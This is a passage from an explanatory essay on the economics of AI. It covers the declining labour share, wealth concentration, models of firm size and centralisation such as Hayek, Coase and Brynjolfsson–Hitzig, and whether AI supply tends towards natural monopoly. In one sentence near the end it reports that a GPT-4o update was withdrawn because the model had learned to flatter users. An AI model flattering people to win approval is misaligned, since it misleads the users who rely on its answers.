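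The assumption most open to doubt is that enough compute can replace any kind of work, since people may want some services because a person provides them. Restrepo replies that quantity can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked one. That is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for the work of a priest or a singer. People still follow human chess tournaments, although computers have been better than the best human players since the 1990s. If people went on spending a tenth of their income on other people's labour for its own sake, the labour share could not fall below 10%, however much compute grew. Most of that money might still go to a few famous performers.

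### The labour share so far

American workers received 53.0% of what nonfarm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from an average of about 64% between 1947 and 2000. The new figure is preliminary, and nonfarm businesses account for only about three quarters of American GDP. Over the latest year, output per hour in those businesses rose by 2.1% and hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 1.0%.

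Some sources give a slightly lower figure for the spring of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* came out before the Bureau revised its data in the autumn, so its figure is not comparable with the 53.0%. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, called 52.8% the labour share of national income, according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* (2026), but it matches the Bureau's figure for nonfarm businesses, which is a narrower measure.

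AI can have caused only a little of the fall in labor's share of income, because most of it came before AI was widely used. GDN Online lists weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad among the causes, and Barr adds market concentration. If the share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, about 0.4 percentage points a year, it would take more than a century to reach zero. Models of full automation therefore describe a break from this trend, so the trend is weak evidence for them.

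In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, an October essay, Krugman (2026) argues that AI could push down labour's share of income without replacing many workers. Companies are spending so much on data centres that they crowd out investment in housing and factories. Data centres employ few people for the money they cost, so demand for labour is lower than it would otherwise be. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. In another essay this year, he said he was more sceptical of some extreme scenarios than he had been a few months before. His larger worry in October was who receives the income that workers lose. If every citizen owned the same amount of capital, a falling labour share would be much less of a problem.

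### Who would own the machines

If the labour share reached zero, people's incomes would depend on the wealth they own, apart from any help from the state. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half hold 2%, according to Federal Reserve survey data that Barr cited in the speech reported by The Tribune. If the poorer half earns 15% of all wages, wages are 60% of income, and capital income is distributed in proportion to wealth, that half receives 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2% = 9.8% of total income. At a labour share of zero, it would receive 2%. If the economy had grown tenfold, that 2% would still be about twice what the group receives now.

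In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider whether wealth would become more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit until a war or some other shock interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so wages rose and the return on capital fell as the rich accumulated more machines. They think he will be right about the future, because accumulating machines that need no workers won't have these effects.

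In the economy in the table above, when ρ = −1, a hundredfold increase in capital reduces the return on each unit from 0.4 to about 0.0001, so there is soon no point in accumulating more. When ρ = 0.5, the same increase reduces the return only to 0.18, and it never drops below 0.16 however much capital there is.

Suppose a group that holds 70% of a country's wealth grows it by 8% a year, while the wealth of everyone else grows by 5%. After 30 years:

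- The group's 70 has become 70 × 1.08^30 ≈ 704.
- Everyone else's 30 has become 30 × 1.05^30 ≈ 130.
- The group's share is 704 / (704 + 130) ≈ 84%.

After 60 years, the group's share would be about 93%. Everyone else would also be more than four times richer after 30 years, so they would lose relative position but not comfort. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If everyone else's wealth grew by 7% a year, the group's share would be only about 76% after 30 years, and with equal rates it would stay at 70%.

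A wealth gap can open even if everyone earns the same return, because living expenses use up a larger share of a poorer family's return. A family with $1 million that earns 8% and spends $30,000 a year increases its wealth by 5%. A family with $1 billion could spend $1 million a year and still increase its wealth by 7.9%. Today a family with no wealth can begin to catch up by saving part of its wages, but without wages it would have nothing to save.

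Fortunes have often broken up. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that only 34 names from the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. Heirs divide estates, spend them and invest them badly. But many of the newcomers had built companies with their own work and ideas, which would be harder if machines were better at both. AI could also manage an inheritance more carefully than most heirs do. Trammell and Patel concluded that, without exceptional generosity from the rich, little except a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would keep inequality from becoming extreme.

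Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that people will go on wanting what other people make, the same argument made about singers and chess players. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) that the scenario takes human control and present property rights for granted. The scenario requires AI systems that can do everything people do and still work for the benefit of shareholders. If that fails, the distribution of shares in 2026 would be a poor guide to who is rich in 2100. This is a serious objection to the forecast, although it gives no reason to expect a more equal result.

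Pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in every company on a market index, give many people some of the income from the machines. Someone with $300,000 in such funds would receive $24,000 a year at a return of 8%, without a job. But the poorer half of Americans have little in any kind of fund, and a twenty-year-old who has not started saving would have no wages to save. Trammell and Patel also point out that much of the growth of AI companies happened while they were private, when ordinary index funds could not buy their shares.

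Competition between AI firms would limit some of the owners' gains and make AI cheaper for everyone who buys it. Barr warned that the owners and managers of a few AI firms will grow much richer if those firms dominate, and said that rivalry has so far kept access to AI fairly broad. Competition would not restore the labour share, because it removes the profit from market power but leaves the ordinary return on machines. In Restrepo's model, markets are perfectly competitive and the owners of compute still end up with almost all income.

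### Owners who lose their customers

Owners might want the public to have money out of self-interest, because their firms need customers. Saint-Paul (2025) modelled how owners would act on this incentive in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, a discussion paper for the labour research institute IZA.

In Saint-Paul's model, people buy goods in a fixed order, necessities first, one unit of each until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, also has a modern method that costs less per unit but needs the same team of skilled staff however many units it makes. The modern method is therefore profitable only if the good has many buyers. AI then replaces the skilled staff. Every owner saves their salaries, but those staff were the people who could afford goods later in the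 order.

Suppose every good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make by the modern method. Unskilled workers earn $100, and skilled workers earned $150 before AI replaced them, so they bought the first fifteen goods. Now everyone earns $100 and buys ten. The makers of the first ten goods keep all their customers and no longer pay skilled salaries, while the makers of the other five have lost their market.

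Those five owners would gain from a basic income, an equal payment to everyone. A tax of one third on profits would fund $20 a person, and people could then buy twelve goods. The maker of the twelfth could sell it again and would keep $3.33 on each sale after tax. But total profit per customer would fall from $50 (ten goods at $5) to $40 (twelve at $3.33), so owners as a group would be worse off.

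The outcome in the model therefore depends on how owners settle policy. If the maker of, say, the twelfth good decides alone, they allow AI and set a basic income just high enough for the public to afford that good. If the government cannot collect enough tax for this, the owner prefers to block AI and keep the skilled jobs. If owners bid for an official's favour, the policy that maximises total profit wins. Makers of necessities can then bid the most, so they get AI with no redistribution. But if the tax rate is fixed in advance and is high enough, lobbying keeps AI blocked.

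Saint-Paul assumes that owners hold political power, and does not derive that power from their wealth. He also assumes that no rival can use AI to copy the modern method. If rivals could, competition would push the price towards $5, and the same $100 would buy twenty goods without any basic income. The workers in his model also keep their unskilled wage, which full automation would put at risk.

The model leaves out the owners' own spending because it treats them as too few to sustain a market for any ordinary good. In a real economy, they could spend their profits on data centres, land or spacecraft. Demand for mass-produced goods could then shrink while total demand held up, as it does in Restrepo's model, where output keeps growing with compute. Owners who sell to each other or to governments would have little commercial reason to support a basic income.

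### Owning shares and controlling a firm

Billionaires hold a smaller share of American wealth than their prominence suggests. Minfin's *Влада великих грошей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a column by Krugman, reports figures from the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick. About five million Americans, many of them small-business owners, have more than $5 million each. Together they have over thirteen times as much wealth as the 400 people on the Forbes list, who hold about 4% of the American total.

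Krugman agrees that these millionaires matter for inequality, but thinks their combined wealth is a poor measure of their power. Several million people with separate interests seldom act together, while one person with a hundred billion dollars can decide alone. The richest 1% of Americans increased their share of wealth from 23.2% in 1979 to 38.3% in 2026, and most of the increase went to the richest 0.01%. According to a New York Times count he cites, 300 billionaires supplied 19% of reported contributions to federal election campaigns in 2024.

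Control of a company can be more concentrated than its ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes. The other shareholders, including millions of people with pensions, receive most of the profits Meta pays out but cannot outvote him. People who invest through an index fund often have no vote, because the fund's manager votes the shares. Investors can sell, but that only transfers the same shares to someone else.

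## Local knowledge and the size of firms

Even someone who owns every share in a company depends on its employees' local knowledge, such as which supplier is about to fail or why a machine keeps jamming. Employees who quit take that knowledge with them. Much of it is tacit, meaning that its holder cannot easily write it down or hand it over. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but might struggle to explain how. If AI could acquire this kind of knowledge, firms might be able to grow much larger.

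### Why firms stop growing

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could get that information. Experts might gather scientific knowledge in one place, he thought, but useful knowledge also includes short-lived local facts, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Someone on the spot has to act on these facts while they are still true. A planner who works from statistics never sees them, because statistics lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

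Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else. Few of them need to know that a mine has closed.

Large firms look like an exception, because managers inside a firm do plan. Employees usually change departments because a manager tells them to, with no price involved. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) explained that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying from someone else. He suggested that internal costs rise with size because managers cope less well with more transactions, they make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment, and some people want higher pay to work in a large firm because they would rather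 run a small one. Full automation would remove the need for this higher pay, and it might weaken the other two limits.

In a footnote, Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organizing work inside a firm, so their effect on firm size depends on which cost they reduce more. Suppose bargaining with outside suppliers costs a carmaker $30 a seat, and managing its own seat factory would cost $40 a seat. If making the seat costs the same either way, the carmaker buys its seats. If AI cuts the bargaining cost to $15 and the management cost to $10, the carmaker will make its own seats and grow. If AI cuts the bargaining cost to $5 instead, the carmaker will keep buying them. AI systems can already help with both bargaining and management, so Coase's theory alone doesn't predict whether firms will grow.

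### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned Hayek's argument into a model to work out what AI would change. The model has a headquarters and two local managers. In one of their examples, a café chain, each manager runs one café. Headquarters owns both cafés under centralised ownership, and each manager owns one under decentralised ownership. The three first agree on who owns what. Each then decides how much effort to make. A manager might study what people in the neighbourhood like to eat, for example. Finally, they divide the profit.

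No contract can list everything useful a manager might learn, so the three bargain over the profit after making their efforts. If bargaining fails, whoever owns a café keeps it. Owning a café therefore improves a manager's fallback, as a rival builder did for the carmaker buying a customised machine, and a better fallback gives her more reason to make the effort. This idea comes from the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990.

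The model divides the profit by a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine the three people joining the business one at a time, in every possible order, with each of them receiving the average of what their arrival adds. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders, and in a sixth of them she joins headquarters alone. In the remaining half, headquarters hasn't arrived yet, so she adds only what she could earn by herself. (The model doesn't allow the two managers to form a partnership without headquarters.)

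The coordination multiplier λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps by buying for both at once. Local autonomy α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could realise without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 to profit when she and headquarters run only her café. If λ = 1.5, it adds $90 when headquarters also directs the other café. Suppose it also adds $90 when all three work together. If α = 0.1, it adds $6 when she works alone, and if α = 0.3 it adds $18. Her share of the gain is then:

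| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Managers own them, α = 0.1 | Managers own them, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together (weight 1/3) | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| With headquarters only (weight 1/6) | $15 | $10 | $10 |
| Alone (weight 1/2) | $0 | $3 | $9 |
| Total | $45 | $43 | $49 |

Whoever owns the café, she never receives the full $90, so she will make less effort than would be best for the three of them. Her incentive is stronger under centralised ownership when α = 0.1, and under decentralised ownership when α = 0.3.

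In general, centralised ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives the condition in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1:

λ > 1 + 3α

With λ = 1.5, the condition holds when α is 0.1, because 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, which is below 1.5, but fails when α is 0.3, because 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which is above it. A manager who could do just as well without headquarters has an α of 1, so λ would have to be above 4.

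The condition leaves out headquarters' effort, so it is sufficient but not necessary for centralised ownership to be more efficient. Suppose an hour of that effort is also worth $60 with one manager and one café, and $90 with one manager and both cafés. Headquarters would receive 2 × $60/6 = $20 of the gain if the managers owned the cafés, and at least 2 × $90/6 = $30 if it owned them. When α = 0.3, centralised ownership would therefore reduce each manager's incentive by $4 and raise headquarters' by at least $10. If headquarters' effort matters enough, centralised ownership can still be better for the managers and headquarters together.

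### How AI could move knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next assume that a café can't run without its manager's knowledge, and that only the manager can hold that knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but reaches a deal with only one manager, it can't run the other café, because it lacks the other manager's knowledge. The gain from coordination disappears, and the manager's $15 in the table falls to $10. Her total under centralised ownership is then $40, against $43 or $49 if she owns the café. Headquarters receives $20 in either case. Local ownership is therefore better for any α above zero, however large λ is. This result is their Proposition 2, and it is Hayek's argument in terms of incentives.

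AI could undo this result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Arkansas can now learn such things from sales data. AI can also pick up skills that experts cannot explain, by learning from recordings of their work. Once headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, the figures in the table apply again, and centralised ownership is better whenever λ is above 1 + 3α. Transferable knowledge makes centralisation possible, but whether it is worthwhile still depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination and how well each could manage alone.

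Headquarters must also be able to use all this knowledge. One estimate that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite puts conscious human reasoning at only about 60 bits a second. They therefore extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K cafés. Centralised ownership is then better if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.1 and λ = 1.5, headquarters must keep track of at least 74 cafés to satisfy the condition. AI raises K because a model can read thousands of documents in the time a manager takes to read one.

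The formula also favours large chains. If headquarters can keep track of every café, the threshold falls from 1 + 3α for two cafés towards 1 + α for very many. With λ = 1.5 and α = 0.3, a chain of two cafés fails the condition but any chain of five or more satisfies it. This assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same λ however many cafés there are, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call quite strong. Five cafés on one street probably gain more from joint management than five in different countries.

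In their model, local ownership helps only because it motivates managers to make an effort, and full automation would remove those managers. If an AI system could study a neighbourhood's tastes as well as any manager, headquarters could run a copy of it in every café and keep the gains from coordination. The model therefore probably understates how far full automation would favour centralised ownership, unless AI systems also need a stake in a business to work well.

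### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several conditions that would still favour local decisions:

- People may keep an advantage at reading faces, at delicate physical work and in rare situations for which little data exists, such as an unusual medical scan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves.
- Messages take time to travel. A drone in combat may have milliseconds to react, and a rover on Mars must wait minutes for instructions from Earth.
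- Even machines can't write contracts that cover everything, so AI systems on the spot may need authority to deal with surprises.
- Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, limit mergers or stop companies from pooling data. People may also simply want a human judge.
- In turbulent periods, people who can react quickly to local events may do better than a distant planner, so the transition to centralised decisions could be long and uneven.

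These conditions affect power differently. Hayek's person on the spot made decisions, but could also quit and take the knowledge with them. An AI system that manages a shop's stock makes local decisions, but its owner can copy, retrain or replace it. A company could leave every such decision to the AI in each shop while one person controlled all the shops. Slow communication would therefore decentralise decisions without distributing power. Laws that require a human professional do more to distribute power, because the professional can refuse, but those laws last only as long as governments keep them.

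How fast knowledge goes out of date may matter too. *The Headless Firm* (2026) starts from Oliver Williamson's theory that each layer of management loses some control over the layer below. If each layer passes on 90% of what its superiors intend, five layers pass on 0.9⁵ = 59%. If AI raised each layer's figure to 99%, five layers would pass on 95%, and much larger firms could work well. But large firms have more systems that depend on one another, so in fields such as law or medicine the cost of keeping up with new knowledge can rise faster than the firm grows. The paper predicts that AI will favour large firms where knowledge is stable and small ones where it changes quickly. This is plausible while people do the updating. If AI did it, a large firm could rewrite its procedures in every branch at once, and its disadvantage might largely disappear.

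### Knowledge can also flow outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI could centralise power but thinks it could also decentralise it. He points out that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. A franchise's head office knows how to market its products and manage its supplies, while the local café often just follows a manual. If AI makes head office's knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan stock without belonging to a chain.

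Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge might flow this way, but argue that centralisation will still be better where local businesses depend heavily on one another. In their terms, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α because she can do more without headquarters. With two managers and λ = 1.5, their condition for centralised ownership fails once α reaches 1/6, so AI that raised a manager's α from 0.1 to 0.2 would make it fail if λ stayed the same. The disagreement is largely about whether AI helps a business run alone more than it helps a chain coordinate its branches, which neither side has measured.

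Goldfarb also argues that AI can give one person the abilities of a department. He cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He adds that coordination doesn't require a single owner, because online marketplaces such as Shopify provide payments and logistics to millions of small sellers. These sellers choose their own products and prices but depend on the marketplace's terms. They are most independent when they can easily move to another marketplace.

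Goldfarb also argues that access to AI may spread quickly. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect more limited access to transformative AI, the more capable kind their paper is about. But a restaurant owner who leaves a chain because AI can replace its head office would have access to the AI without owning it, so the supplier could raise its prices or cut her off. Goldfarb accepts that the outcome depends on having several competing models, and he thinks open models would help. He also warns that spreading AI widely would spread dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks.

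Knowledge can flow outward and inward in the same workplace. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a large company that gave its customer support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies in real time. The less skilled agents became much more productive, while the productivity of experienced agents barely changed. The assistant had been trained on records of how agents handled customers, so it passed know-how from the best agents to beginners. But the company controlled the assistant, and the best agents became easier to replace.

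### Workers, experts and AI

Firms also exist because expertise is scarce. Ide and Talamàs (2025) model this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, less knowledgeable people become workers, who take on problems and pass those they can't solve to a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. If each worker can solve a fraction z of problems and each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, one solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. With h = 0.5, a solver can support four workers who each solve half their problems, or ten who each solve 80%.

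AI adds a very large number of agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Their effects depend on whether they are autonomous. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice, so it helps the least knowledgeable people most by answering their questions without competing for their jobs. Autonomous AI can also do the jobs, and it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can each direct a team of AI workers. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because more of the available computing power does useful work.

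The effect on firm size can change direction as autonomous AI improves. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), basic autonomous AI, which has the knowledge of today's workers, pushes people towards specialised problem solving and makes firms smaller. Advanced autonomous AI, which has the knowledge of today's problem solvers, pushes people back into routine work and makes firms larger, according to *How AI Could Reshape Work and the Economy*, a summary of the research. If that is right, a fall in firm size over the next few years wouldn't refute Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, because firms might grow later.

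The model assumes that every firm can rent the same AI on equal terms in a competitive market, so it leaves out the power an AI supplier could gain by favouring some firms over others. Its experts also gain only while some problems are too hard for AI. Once AI can solve every problem, it never needs human help, and Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people lose too. If there is also more computing power than work to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Full automation would combine these two conditions, so any gains for experts would come before it.

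Ide and Talamàs have limited evidence for that period. They cite a study by Berger and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, job postings fell for office roles that require little knowledge and rose for roles such as executives. This fits what they predict for basic autonomous AI, though other economic changes in those years could have had a similar effect. They also cite a 2024 study of materials scientists, but MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in that study's data.

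### The evidence on firm size

Information technology centralised decisions in some firms before modern AI. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, its co-founder, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central buyers decided what each store would stock.

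Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite decades of rising concentration in American industry and research connecting it to spending on information technology. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and only about a quarter by 2017. Cheaper imports, superstores and mergers also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from technology. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests why AI might have a stronger effect on concentration than earlier software. AI agents keep improving with additional data, and a firm can copy each improvement to all of its agents at once, so the largest firm could learn fastest.

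Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that firms that invested more in information technology grew mainly in sales, not in number of employees. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of concentration. The messaging company WhatsApp had about 55 employees and some 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. The deal added few employees but increased the power of one of the largest firms.

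The same problem affects the prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will make possible a billion-dollar company with only one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a step towards centralisation, and Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation. The answer depends on what such companies replace. Economic power would be more distributed if thousands of them took customers from a few giants, but less distributed if one of them replaced a thousand family businesses, even though the average firm would then be smaller. Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in 2025, gives little support to either side. The shop lost money after some very bad decisions, but it was an early experiment, and newer models have since surpassed the one it used.

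According to the Census Bureau, people in the United States filed about 3.5 million applications to start businesses in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023. AI can't have started this rise, because most of it came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Many applicants also never hire anyone, and the number of firms is a poor measure of their importance. A million one-person firms with revenue of $50,000 each would take in $50 billion, about a fourteenth of Amazon's revenue. Small firms' share of sales would be much better evidence. A rise in that share would support Goldfarb's view, while a continued fall in industries that use AI heavily would support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's.

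### Knowing what people want

Better data collection doesn't answer all of Hayek's argument. He described the economic problem as how to use resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know." An AI system might know about every half-empty ship and still have to find out whether a family would prefer a larger flat or a shorter journey to work. Companies already predict customers' tastes from past purchases, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the predictions are less accurate for people with unusual tastes. People's priorities can also change when they learn what they would have to give up.

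If a central planner asked people what they want, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Many would say they urgently need the larger flat if they gave up nothing by saying so. A price discourages this, because anyone who takes the flat has to give up something else. Even a very capable planner might therefore keep prices for consumer goods, as Lange's scheme did.

Knowing their own wants gives people less power than know-how gives a manager. An owner who can't run a business without a manager has to offer that manager good terms. A customer's preferences matter commercially only if the customer has money to spend, and under full automation most people might have no wages.

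## Whether the supply of AI tends to monopoly

A firm that replaces its employees with AI becomes a customer of whoever supplies the AI, and its bargaining position depends on whether it can switch to another supplier. Several economists and lawyers expect very few suppliers, because one large supplier might be able to serve everyone more cheaply than several smaller ones.

### The arithmetic of natural monopoly

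Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more firms could. This usually happens when a firm must pay a large cost once, however much it sells, such as the cost of laying a railway line. For an AI supplier, the main such cost is training, which means running vast amounts of data through a model on thousands of chips until it performs well. Answering a customer's request with the finished model costs very little.

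Suppose training costs $10 billion and running the model costs $2 per million tokens. The average cost of a million tokens is then:

| Units sold in total (1 unit = 1 million tokens) | One supplier | Two equal suppliers | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $12 | $22 | 83% |
| 10 billion | $3 | $4 | 33% |
| 100 billion | $2.10 | $2.20 | 5% |

A supplier that sells ten billion units could charge $4 and make a profit, while a rival that sells one billion would lose $8 on every unit at that price. Two equal suppliers with identical models would also struggle, because each could win customers by undercutting the other until the price was close to $2 and neither could recover its $10 billion. A newcomer who foresees this will probably stay out.

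The bottom row is much less favourable to monopoly because the training cost is small relative to the market. The tendency towards monopoly therefore depends heavily on whether training costs grow as fast as sales. If a competitive model cost $100 billion to train by the time the market reached 100 billion units, the average costs would be $3 and $4 again.

The table also treats a model as a long-lived asset, like a railway line. A leading model may be out of date within a year, so the leader has to pay to train a new one and rivals get another chance to overtake it. But a shorter life also raises the cost per unit, for challengers as well as the leader, because the training cost is spread over fewer units. A model that sells five billion units a year costs $3 per unit if it lasts two years and $4 if it lasts one.

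Models also differ in what they do well. If one is better at writing code and another at reading contracts, a law firm may keep paying $5 for the contracts model when the coding model costs $3. Both suppliers can then cover their training costs, and many firms will buy from both.

### The case for a few suppliers

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) tend towards natural monopoly. Besides the economies of scale in the table, they pointed to economies of scope, where one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. With minor changes, a model that plans holidays can also check computer code. Its developer can spread the training cost over travel, software and many other industries, while a company that built a comparable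 model only for travel agents would have to recover the whole cost from them.

They also thought newcomers would struggle to get what they need:

- Data. The largest technology companies hold enormous private collections of emails, searches and videos, which others cannot simply download.
- Talent. People who can build leading models take years to train, and most already work for the leaders. A newcomer has to pay them extra to join a weaker company.
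- Computing power. Chips are scarce and the bill for training keeps growing. One projection that Vipra and Korinek cite has the cost of a single model exceeding the GDP of the United States by 2036 on current trends, which mainly shows that those trends cannot last.

These obstacles are much lower for models a little behind the best. Older chips are enough, more engineers know the methods, and less depends on tacit knowledge. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it. Their later version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), again attributed the tendency towards concentration to economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent.

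They considered network effects, where a product improves as more people use it, fairly minor for AI. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave them more weight. In their account, the first popular product collects fresh data from its users, which improves the next version and attracts more users. A rival with an equally good design but no users never gets that data. Narechania and Sitaraman expected many fields to end up with only one or a few models.

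Narechania and Sitaraman also doubted that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would solve the problem. A company that downloads a free model still needs chips and usually rents them from one of the large cloud providers. Some licences forbid using the model to compete with the company that released it. That company may be giving the model away to attract developers to its other products, much as Microsoft encouraged outsiders to write programs for Windows. It could stop releasing new versions once it had attracted those developers, although it could not take back the old ones.

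### The case against natural monopoly

The most direct reply is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), by a philosopher and a law professor. It covers only the market for general-purpose models, not chips or cloud computing.

They first compare the cost of training with demand. By their rough figures, a company might spend $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and take in more than $10 billion. If a second company served half the customers with its own model, the industry's costs would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%, a modest price for giving customers a choice.

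The result depends on what counts as a fixed cost. Vipra and Korinek note that published cost estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. If trial runs and research brought the fixed cost to $5 billion, a second supplier would raise the total cost from $10 billion to $15 billion. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, and attribute this mostly to spending on research and growth. But a supplier that stopped research would soon fall behind, so research is a fixed cost that every rival has to pay.

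Goldstein and Salib also argue that high fixed costs don't always produce a natural monopoly. Once a factory reaches its capacity, someone has to build another, and a second firm may do it as cheaply as the first. This argument fits data centres better than models, because a supplier can copy a trained model onto any number of chips without training it again. Identical models would still meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly, because one supplier could sell them at a lower total cost than several could. Goldstein and Salib's stronger claim is that having several suppliers wastes little, and that the rivalry between them produces innovation worth far more than the waste.

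#### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib's central argument is that matching the leader soon becomes cheap. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a $10 billion model for $5 billion after eight months and for $1.25 billion after two years. They ask readers to imagine a nineteenth-century railway whose rivals could lay the same track at a cost that halved every eight months.

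They put the followers' usual delay at about six months, when halving alone would still leave a bill of nearly $6 billion. Their claim that following is cheap that early therefore relies more on the fact that a model's performance rises much more slowly than the computing power used to train it, so a rival can spend far less and end up only slightly worse. For example, if doubling performance takes a thousand times the computing power, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches about 79% of its performance. How much the missing 21% is worth depends on the task. It may hardly matter for drafting emails, but a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do might pay a great deal for it.

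Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million on training its V3 model, against more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. V3 was better than GPT-4, but it came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, not "just a year" as they write. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a fairer comparison and gives a lag of seven months. DeepSeek's next model, R1, followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by about four months. These cases come from a period when leading models cost far less than $10 billion to train, so they are weaker evidence about how quickly rivals could follow a model that expensive.

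The $5 million covers only the training run. The law professor Jonathan Barnett cites industry analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending, including infrastructure, at about $500 million. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the run for $5 million, because DeepSeek has done the research and published it. That is true for a company that already has the chips and engineers, but only if someone publishes the research. OpenAI kept the size and design of GPT-4 secret in 2023.

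#### Whether users' data still matters

The data loop has probably become a weaker argument for monopoly since 2024. Until then, developers improved their models mainly by feeding them more text. Much of the progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib think suppliers now compete mainly to build good practice problems and realistic software environments, which requires few users. Too much user feedback can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had learned to flatter people.

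This weakens Vipra and Korinek's argument less than Narechania and Sitaraman's. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that simulated practice replaces data with computing power, so the advantage might pass from the company with the most users to the company with the most chips. Customer data could also become important again if models have to learn physical or office work that nobody can simulate well. Goldstein and Salib accept that possibility and give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by directing a person over video, but they find little evidence for it so far.

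#### Prices and new entrants

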